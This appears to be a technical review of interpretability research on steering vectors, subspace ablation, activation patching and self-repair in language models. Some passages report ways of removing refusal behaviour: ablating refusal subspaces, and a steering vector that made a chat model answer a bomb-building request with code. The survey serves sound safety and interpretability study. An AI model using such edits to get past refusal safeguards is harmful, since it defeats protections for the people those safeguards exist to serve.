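Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reached a very different conclusion about one side effect, the change in how often a model complies with harmful requests. They steered six models along directions for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and compared each direction with the model's refusal direction. The cosine between the two directions explained 85% to 91% of the variance in the side effect in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Removing the refusal component from the steering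 vectors reduced the side effect, which suggests that the overlap was part of the cause.

Ong and colleagues ran a similar check and found no such relationship. The correlation between a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models, and the confidence intervals excluded correlations above 0.19.

The cosine's symmetry is not a problem in either study, because with a single side effect the cosine only has to rank the steering directions, not predict effects in reverse. It should rank them well if the refusal direction lies close to the sensitivity direction for refusal. Li and colleagues made that more likely by testing many candidate directions and keeping the one that controlled refusal best. Ong and colleagues used an ordinary difference in means, and their refusal score also counted redirecting the user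 or adding heavy caveats. The positive result is less secure than its percentages suggest, because the p-value for the smallest model implies that each regression used only about nine steering directions, compared with 46 to 51 in the other study, and the figures come from the test setting where the effect was clearest. A high cosine with a well-tested refusal direction is a reason for concern, but a low one does not show that an edit is safe.

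### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix from unsteered text. Their method treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently, so it can predict that steering behaviour A affects B differently from how steering B affects A.

They began with 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. For each answer, they recorded the activation at the layer where they steer and at a second layer four or five layers later, and had the judge score all 67 behaviours. For each behaviour j, they fitted a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation. They also used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

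If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, then Wvᵢ is the predicted change at the later layer, and the forecast for behaviour j is how far that change goes along the probe:

forecast = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

In the two-entry example, W is the matrix above and the probes are the two axes. Steering A gives W(1, 0) = (1, −0.5), so the forecast for B is −0.5. Steering B gives W(0, 1) = (0.5, 1), so the forecast for A is 0.5. Both forecasts have the correct sign.

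The forecast also equals ⟨vᵢ, Wᵀrⱼ⟩, which has the same form as the first-order cross-effect gᵀa. Here Wᵀrⱼ is a single estimate of behaviour j's sensitivity direction, used for all prompts. But W is not a Jacobian, because it is fitted to how activations occur together in ordinary text. If two features usually appear together, W may predict that an edit along one causes a change along the other, even when the later layers would not produce that change.

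To test the forecast on a new steering direction, the researchers ranked the direction's predicted side effects and compared that ranking with the measured one. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
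| Cosine after rescaling | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes on the actual change | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The researchers also looked at the largest 10% of the forecasts, ignoring sign. These had the right sign in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the largest 10% of the cosine's predictions had the right sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases, and the forecast's small advantage could be due to chance. Its advantage is clearer in the rankings.

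The forecast is no better at finding the largest side effects. The largest tenth of its predicted effects contained only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be large, although it gave at least 90% of those the right sign. The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is steered. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour explains 5% to 15%. If someone has measured which behaviours usually change under steering, those measurements would be a better way to predict which will change most.

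The matrix W improves the forecast less than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the strength of its penalty using the measured side effects of other behaviours. With a fixed penalty, the forecast's correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, and it outperformed the probes without W only in Qwen.

Even so, these results show that some entanglement can arise without nonlinearity, because the forecast is linear in the steering direction and still predicts part of the matrix. The measured effects were also close to linear in the strength of the edit. Adding a curved term to the straight-line fits typically explained only 6% to 8% more of the variance. The effects may have been this close to linear partly because the researchers avoided strengths that degraded the text.

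Most of the forecast's error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in the later activation instead of Wvᵢ, the forecast improved noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B. They then replaced the probes with linear readouts fitted to the measured side effects of steering, again using the actual change, and the rank correlations on held-out directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So a linear function of the later activation can predict the side effects much better than the probes do. A probe finds a direction that correlates with a behaviour in ordinary text, which need not be the direction that produces the behaviour.

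The matrix covers one edit at a time, so it doesn't show how edits interact. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits such as sycophancy, humour and optimism. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The researchers call a pair destructive if each trait scores more than 20 points lower when the two are steered together than when it is steered alone. Some pairs were destructive, but none of the 51 that included a trait the model already shows strongly without steering were.

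A drop of this kind combines two things. By the four-run formula,

Y(both) − Y(A only) = [Y(B only) − Y(neither)] + interaction

where Y is the score for trait A. Say the score is 40 without steering, 80 with A's edit, 15 with B's and 55 with both. Adding B's edit costs trait A 25 points, but the interaction is zero, because B's edit costs 25 points on its own too. If the score without steering is close to zero, however, B's edit alone cannot lower it by 20 points, and a drop that large must involve an interaction.

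### Overlap between subspaces

A behaviour may depend on several directions, so comparing single directions could miss some of the overlap. Sharma and colleagues compared two-dimensional subspaces in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment used five categories of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy.

They ran the model on each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other. For each category, they subtracted the average difference and kept the two directions along which the remaining differences varied most. These directions span a subspace that describes how the difference varies between requests, and it need not contain the usual difference-in-means direction. The edit ablates this subspace. The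 score is the log-probability of answering "REFUSE" minus that of answering "COMPLY", measured on new requests from each category.

In the three smaller models, ablating these subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times as large as ablating random ones. But on average, each ablation changed at least one other category as much as its own. Using more directions made the ablations less selective. In Gemma-2-9B, going from two directions to three barely changed the effect on the intended category, from 4.3 to 4.2, but raised the average effect on the others from 3.8 to 5.1.

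The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the against-policy subspace lowered the score on harmful requests by 6.71, while ablating the harmful subspace lowered the score on against-policy requests by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues describe categories like against-policy as upstream control points whose effects spread widely. A simpler description is that one edit was strong and the other weak. Ablating the harmful subspace lowered the score by only 0.47 even on harmful requests, while ablating the against-policy subspace lowered it by 6.7 to 8.7 in every category. All five categories share one score, so these are effects on a single decision, to refuse or comply, across different topics. Differences in strength alone could not produce the opposite signs in the 67-behaviour matrix.

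Overlap was only weakly related to the size of the effects. The rank correlation was 0.24 across the three smaller models, and ranged from 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.46 in Llama-3-8B. Some pairs had little overlap but a large effect, or the reverse. In Gemma-2-9B, the deceptive and harmful subspaces had an overlap of 0.09, but ablating the deceptive subspace lowered the score on harmful requests by 6.99. The sexual and deceptive subspaces had an overlap of 0.69, but ablating the sexual subspace changed the score on deceptive requests by only 1.03.

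The pair with low overlap isn't a clean case of separate edits interfering, because the researchers didn't measure overlap on the same subspaces they ablated. To measure what categories share beyond the decision itself, they pooled the differences from all categories, found the two main directions of variation that correlated best with the score, and removed this "decision subspace" before measuring overlap. For the ablations, they used the original subspaces, without this removal.

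Suppose the decision lies along the first axis, category A's subspace contains the first and second axes, and category B's contains the first and third. The overlap is 0.5. Removing the first axis from both subspaces leaves A with the second axis and B with the third, so the overlap falls to zero. But ablating either original subspace still removes the first axis. Two edits can therefore delete the same decisive direction even when the reported overlap is low. In Llama-3-8B, removing the decision subspace lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, it made little difference on average, though individual pairs may have changed more.

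Sharma and colleagues propose that the effects also depend on how close the ablated subspace is to the decision subspace, and some results support this. They repeated the experiment for sycophancy in Llama-3-8B, using statements from different subjects as the categories. The science subspace came within 8° of the decision subspace, and ablating it lowered the scores for other subjects by 5 to 7. The subspace for matters of opinion came no closer than 32°, and ablating it lowered the other subjects' scores by 1 to 2.

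The refusal results are less clear. For each category, the table shows the smallest angle between that category's subspace and the decision subspace, and the average effect of ablating the category's subspace on the other four categories. Both are measured eight layers before the output.

| Ablated category | Angle, Gemma-2-9B | Effect, Gemma-2-9B | Angle, Mistral-7B | Effect, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
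| Copyright | 37° | +3.2 | 72° | −1.5 |
| Against policy | 49° | −7.8 | 65° | −15.2 |
| Harmful | 57° | −0.3 | 73° | −0.2 |
| Deceptive | 75° | −7.4 | 35° | −0.5 |
| Sexual | 80° | +0.8 | 56° | −16.8 |

In Mistral-7B, the deceptive subspace was by far the closest to the decision subspace but had one of the smallest effects. In Gemma-2-9B, it was one of the farthest and had one of the largest effects. For several of the larger models, the researchers report that subspaces farther from the decision subspace had larger effects, the reverse of what they proposed.

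The first-order formula helps to explain why neither measure is reliable. If P is the projection onto A's subspace, ablating that subspace changes the score on one of B's requests by about

−gᵀPh

where h is the activation on that request and g is the score's sensitivity direction. B's subspace does not appear in the formula. Overlap can help only indirectly, by indicating how far the activations on B's requests extend into A's subspace. Closeness to the decision subspace says something about g but nothing about h. For example, let A's subspace consist of the first two axes and let g = (1, 0, 0), so that the subspace contains the sensitivity direction. If h = (4, 5, 2), the ablation lowers the score by 4. If h = (0, 5, 2), it has no first-order effect. Removing a whole subspace is a large edit, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a prediction needs the activations as well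 as the two subspaces.

### Couplings created by training

Cross-effects also depend on what a model has learned. In the *Behavioral Couplings* experiment, steering a model towards a love of owls made it choose the acacia as its favourite tree, but only after the model was trained on documents about a character that loves owls and acacias. The other two characters were an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a rubber duck that explains science playfully and urges people to give up their human friends.

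Training on the documents alone, 1,000 for each character mixed with ordinary web text, had almost no visible effect. The model never showed the second behaviour in 100 test answers for each character. The researchers then trained it further on questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. The second behaviour then also appeared, in 49% to 93% of answers depending on the character. Without the documents, the same further training never produced the second behaviour.

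Instructing the model to show the first behaviour had a similar effect, producing the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average. The links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents linking a love of acacias to a love of the Korean city of Gumi. Training on owls alone then made the model name Gumi as its favourite city every time, although no document mentioned owls and Gumi together.

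Training on a different first behaviour, such as a love of cats or eagles, produced the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers. For the owl character, the documents may have taught this selectivity directly, because the instructions for writing them specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

For the duck character, the link worked in only one direction. Training on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of answers for the owl and 97% for the alien, but in none for the duck. The researchers suggest that the training answers, which discouraged friendships in an ordinary tone, may have taught the model not to talk like a rubber duck.

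The steering results do not show whether training on the documents changed the steering vector or the later layers' response to it, because the researchers computed a new vector for each model. Applying one model's vector to the other would help separate these explanations.

Such links would be hard to predict from unsteered text. Before steering or further training, the model trained on text about owls and acacias never named the acacia as its favourite tree, so a probe for that preference would have had no examples to learn from.

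## Interactions found by patching and knocking out components

Most measurements so far concern cross-effects. Researchers have studied interactions mostly between whole components (attention heads and MLPs), often on one small task.

A model given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which form a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour). Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads use this information to suppress "John", and name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Performance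 is usually measured by the log-odds of "Mary" over "John".

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of 1,000 such prompts with a corrupted prompt that has the same wording but new names, none of them repeated, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These pairs allow two measures of how much a head matters. Noising puts the head's corrupted output into the clean run, and the resulting fall in the score is the head's natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run, and the resulting rise in the score is its pure indirect effect (PIE).

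The two methods can disagree even though both swap the same two outputs of the same head, because later layers receive the head's output only as part of the residual stream, together with what earlier layers and the other heads in its layer wrote. Information about the prompt therefore always has a path around the patched head, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the bypass. A patch changes the head's output but not the bypass. An MLP also has a bypass, because its layer adds its output to the vector it read.

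Let Y(bypass, head) be the score when the bypass and the head's output each come from the clean or the corrupted prompt. Later components are not held fixed, so they respond to whatever sum they receive. The two effects are

NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

and the difference between them is

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

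So NIE = PIE + INT, and INT is the four-run interaction defined earlier. The two changes are switching the head's output from corrupted to clean and switching the bypass from corrupted to clean. PIE is what the head's clean output achieves without help from a clean bypass, and INT is how much more it achieves with that help. The full gap between the clean and corrupted scores has one more part, the effect of switching the bypass while the head keeps its corrupted output. (Terms vary here. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the name for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE.)

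Two hypothetical cases show how much the measures can differ. In the first, either of two heads is enough for the model to give the right answer, while in the second, both are necessary. In each case, the patch changes one head, and the other is part of the bypass.

| Case | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
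| Both heads are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Noising would miss the head in the first case, and denoising would miss it in the second.

In real models, the two methods' rankings of the heads can be nearly identical or nearly unrelated, depending on the task, the corrupted prompts and the model. The table gives rank correlations between NIE and PIE across all heads.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
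|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (comparing years) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement is highest when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. In subject–verb agreement tasks, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. Switching between such similar prompts changes both the head's output and the bypass very little, so the interaction is small by the curvature bound.

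Choosing more similar prompts is a poor way to remove interactions, because it can hide components that matter. If the corrupted prompt only swaps "John" and "Mary", it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly on both prompts. None of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, then ranks in the top 26 under noising. When all the names are replaced, one of them ranks second.

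### Interactions of individual heads

The table shows five heads from the indirect-object circuit. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

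L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Its clean output raises the log-odds of the right name by 2.575 even when the rest of the model runs on the wrong names. But corrupting its output in the clean run lowers the log-odds by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, so it ranks 12th by NIE. Corrupting L9H6's output actually improves the score, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head, one of the three name movers, harms the task.

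L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run, where the bypass contains no other sign of a repeated name, has almost no effect, but corrupting it in the clean run causes a drop of 1.082. Ranking heads by PIE to avoid interactions would miss most heads like this one. Nine heads detect repeated names or support that detection. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising.

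Negative name movers push towards the wrong name. L10H7 does so in both runs, but somewhat less in the clean one.

These interactions must come from normalization, attention and the MLPs, because fixed vectors added at the same place don't interact in a linear network and the final softmax cancels out of log-odds. However, the figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts exceeded the size of its mean, so a head's average interaction may describe few individual prompts well.

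### Ablating several components at once

After scoring heads one by one, researchers usually remove a whole set of them. The individual scores may not predict the effect of removing the set, because any pair or larger group of the removed heads can interact. A set of 26 heads contains about 67 million groups of two or more.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated sets of heads by giving them their outputs from the corrupted prompt. Ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating the 26 in the circuit:

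| Ablated heads | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects in the first two rows added, the score would fall by 6.19. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads help the model choose the right name, and ablating them lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the score by about 1.1, so they must now be pushing the model towards the wrong name. Averaging does not explain this result, because ablating everything did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

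Ablating two components together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in the Greater-Than task. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should complete it with a number above 41. The score is the average logit (the token's score before softmax) of the endings above 41 minus the average logit of the others. The researchers ablated GPT-2 small's early MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so ablating MLP1 had a larger effect (0.590) when MLP2 was already ablated.

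Earlier work had described these MLPs as mostly a chain, each relying on the ones before it. In a chain, the joint effect should be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because removing a component matters less once it has lost its input. Several pairs behaved this way. For example, ablating MLP0 and MLP2 together had an effect 0.391 smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude from the other result that MLP1 and MLP2 partly do the same job, so each can compensate when the other is removed.

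A linear network could produce the same numbers even if the two MLPs shared no function. Suppose MLP1 adds 1 to the score, while MLP2 adds 1 and also cancels 0.4 of what MLP1 wrote, so the score is 1.6. Ablating either MLP alone lowers the score by 0.6, to 1. Ablating both lowers it by 1.6, which is 0.4 more than the sum of the separate effects. As in the earlier example of ablations at different depths, the two ablations interact because the first changes how much the second removes. The Greater-Than result therefore shows that the separate scores understate what the two MLPs do together, but it doesn't show why. The single-head interactions above, however, cannot arise in a linear network.

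Ablating pairs of heads also distinguishes relationships that look alike in the single-head scores. S-inhibition heads rely on the heads that detect repeated names. For all 36 such pairs, ablating both heads lowered the score by less than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. The negative name movers also rely on the S-inhibition heads, but they hurt performance. Ablating L10H7 normally improves the score by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 has been ablated. Both the repetition detectors and the negative name movers have positive INT, so a researcher could not use INT alone to determine which of these heads the task needs.

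### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for the loss of an ablated one. Wang and colleagues observed this in the indirect-object circuit. When they ablated the name mover heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, contributed more to the right answer.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to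 be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they ablated middle attention layers, later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the score.

"The Hydra Effect" describes two mechanisms that compensate for an ablated attention layer. In one example of the first, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The second mechanism involves late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer. They lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

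In the second mechanism, a later component partly cancels an earlier one's output, so no backup component is needed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate it with a component that adds x to a token's score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3x rather than x. A linear layer can produce this cancellation, which is the same kind as in the example with two MLPs.

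Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. In several families of models, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and overcorrect on another, giving the correct next token a higher score than before the ablation.

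Part of the repair came from normalization. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up everything that remains. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this made up for roughly 30% of its direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. Much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons, different ones on different prompts, that stopped cancelling the head's output. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into states that no text would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky because it changes the norm of the stream the most.

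The reason models repair themselves is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but the Chinchilla model repairs itself too and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that the stream holds an estimate of the answer and many layers correct its remaining errors. A later head that can copy names would then do so whenever no earlier head has. However, they note that induction heads do not seem to have such backups.

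Layers also correct one another without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often added the missing direction back. The next layer's Jacobian shows that it cancels some of the strongest directions in the previous output almost completely and reinforces others by about half.

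This matters for edits because the next layer may partly cancel one steering vector and reinforce another added at the same layer, depending on their directions. But the effect cannot explain the backups in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families without it.

### Finding backups by removing heads together

The strongest evidence on backup heads comes from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They set heads' outputs to zero in GPT-2 small and measured how far the log-odds of the right name fell from their starting value of 2.57.

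| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing only the main name movers or only the backups does little damage, but removing both groups does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Random sets of 11 heads had joint effects close to the sum, so ablating that many heads doesn't generally cause the excess.

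The researchers also added up how much each group contributes directly to the score. Before the ablation, the three name movers contributed 2.52. Ablating them raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of the remaining 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the recovery. Some of the other half may come from the negative name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that L10H7, which normally pushes towards the wrong name, helps the right one after the name movers are ablated.

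To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The score fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. Normalization explains little of the response. With the normalization divisors held at their normal values, removing the name movers still increased the effect of ablating a backup by about 80% as much. The backups also respond gradually. As the researchers turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew by a similar amount at each step.

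Ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish a backup that does nothing in the normal model from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. This growth combines all of the head's interactions with the removed set, so they don't have to be measured separately. Given one known backup and one other head, the ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method applied to the normal model. A ranking based on which heads are active together reached 93%, but ablating the heads it picked reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups less closely. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure for their ranking dropped to about 40%, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the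 model is disturbed. The user must supply the first set of heads, and only this circuit has a documented list of backups to check the method against.

The list of backups is uncertain. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. They replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from corrupted prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues used zeros, so which components count as backups may depend partly on the removal method.

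*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the circuit study) found a similar pattern for copying repeated sequences. Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to estimate how strongly each component's output lines up with what each later component reads. Grouping the heads by these links produced a community of 30 that contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which let it copy a sequence it has seen before. To measure copying, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens twice and recorded how much better it predicted them the second time. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Fixing all 30 removed 94.7%, while fixing comparable random sets typically removed 1.9%.

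Wang describes the other 25 heads as almost inert individually and concludes that they are redundant, which would imply a large interaction. But he does not compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, and some of the 25 may be earlier heads that supply information to the induction heads rather than substitute for them.

### Error or information?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are worth measuring in their own right, even though they make it harder to give a component a single importance score. First, no available correction works. Using PIE misses the heads that depend on others, and using similar prompts hides the same heads in a different way. Second, interactions in the indirect-object circuit largely follow the heads' known roles. They are negative for the name movers and positive for the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repeated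 names. A large interaction is also a sign that a head's importance depends on the prompt. They compare this to a medical study in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infections by a stomach bacterium in younger people and fewer in older people, so a single average would have misrepresented both groups.

The interaction is most useful as a warning that the two methods may disagree. Noising already requires a clean and a corrupted run, so one extra patched run per component is enough to calculate the interaction, and a value near zero means that the methods agree. The interaction is less useful for discovering what a component does. The researchers could match interactions to roles because Wang and colleagues had already identified the roles by ablating groups of heads. The researchers acknowledge that the values would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are more diffuse,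 and that single-head values don't show which other components are involved. A negative interaction suggested that the three disputed backups were interchangeable with the name movers, but the joint ablations did not support this.

### Separate components can share a subspace

These experiments show that edits to separate components interact, but separate components don't necessarily write to orthogonal subspaces. The heads of GPT-2 small have to share dimensions of the residual stream, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads with the same function overlap more than others. All the name movers raise "Mary" over "John", so their outputs must overlap along the direction that separates those two names. Patrawala and colleagues found overlap between whole layers, whose outputs opposed each other. In the decomposition of NIE, the head's change interacts with the change in the entire bypass,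 and the two changes need not be orthogonal.

Wang's map measures how well the directions one head writes match the directions a later head reads, a kind of overlap that is more relevant to whether one component affects another. For the path through the later head's keys, 55% of head pairs in GPT-2 small were clearly more aligned than chance and 34% were clearly less aligned. The less aligned pairs were closer to orthogonal than random subspaces would be, but not fully orthogonal, and an earlier head can still affect a later one through the components between them.

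Some of the interactions might therefore shrink if researchers removed the overlap between the two edits. The curvature formula gives no reason to expect them to vanish, because it depends on the curvature of the later layers and not on the angle between the edits. A direct test would split each patch into a part that overlaps with the other component's patch and a part orthogonal to it, then repeat the four runs with only the orthogonal parts. None of these studies ran this test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues came closest, finding mostly zero interaction in artificial transformers that store each variable in its own orthogonal subspace, but those models are also built so that each operation reads only the variables it needs.

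## Why an edit's effect does not identify the subspace the model uses

A model may not use a subspace to produce a behaviour, even when editing that subspace changes the behaviour as intended. Many other directions may have the same effect, so the edit's success doesn't single out the one the researcher tried. The edit may also work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

### More than 800 orthogonal directions for writing code

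A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, gives an extreme example of the first problem. It began with a steering vector that made the model answer in code when added at layer 8. The model would normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but with this vector it wrote a Python class called "Bomb". The experimenter recorded the steered activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens, and used gradient descent to find another vector for layer 8 that reproduced them. After each step, the search removed any component along the original vector or those already found.

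Repeating the search produced more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors, most of which made the model write code. Later vectors mostly made it answer in ordinary prose, sometimes complying with the request and sometimes refusing. This model's residual stream has room for 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors, but after about 1,550 the search returned vectors that shrank towards zero.

One explanation is that all the vectors have a small component along the same direction. For example, these four vectors are mutually orthogonal, but the first entry of each is 1:

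(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

If the later layers respond only to the first entry, all four vectors have the same effect. The first axis is then the sensitivity direction, and the four vectors are different ways to move the activation along it.

The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 of them share a direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. The vectors in the experiment had a length of about 20, so each could have a component of up to 0.7 along the shared direction. The original vector had a length of 7 and would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. This would explain why the new vectors had to be so long, and why those the experimenter shortened to a length of 7 stopped working.

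A test with averaged vectors complicates this explanation. When the experimenter steered with the average of the first 20 vectors, the model refused as usual, even though averaging preserves the shared component and partly cancels the rest. The model produced code again only when the experimenter rescaled the averages to about the length of the individual vectors, which for 20 vectors would raise the shared component from 0.7 to about 3. So the vectors may share a direction, but the model's response can't depend linearly on that direction alone.

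The experimenter and other researchers suggested several alternative explanations. The model might represent common features such as code redundantly, though 800 copies seem far more than it would need. The vectors might push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. Their length fits this idea, but the search did not penalise length, and the vectors also worked on other prompts. Each vector might instead promote a different token typical of code, after which the model continues writing code. None of these explanations has clear support, and they would also need to be tested on the orthogonal refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

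If the vectors do share a direction, the rest of each vector must have little effect on the model. The search required all the vectors to produce similar activations at layer 16, but a vector of length 20 with a component of 0.7 along the shared direction is almost orthogonal to that direction.

### Adding directions that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that ignored directions make it impossible to identify a steering vector from its effects. To first order, steering changes the model's token scores by αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the edited activation to those scores. If n is a direction for which Jn = 0, then

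J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n has the same effect as v. Suppose the activation has three entries and J passes on only the first two. The edits (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have identical effects, although their cosine is only 0.2. Since n can have any length, infinitely many vectors share the effect.

The algebra is correct, but J varies from prompt to prompt, so n has to be a direction that the later layers ignore on every prompt. Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that most directions have a small but nonzero effect. The argument therefore applies to real models only approximately, for directions that the later layers almost ignore.

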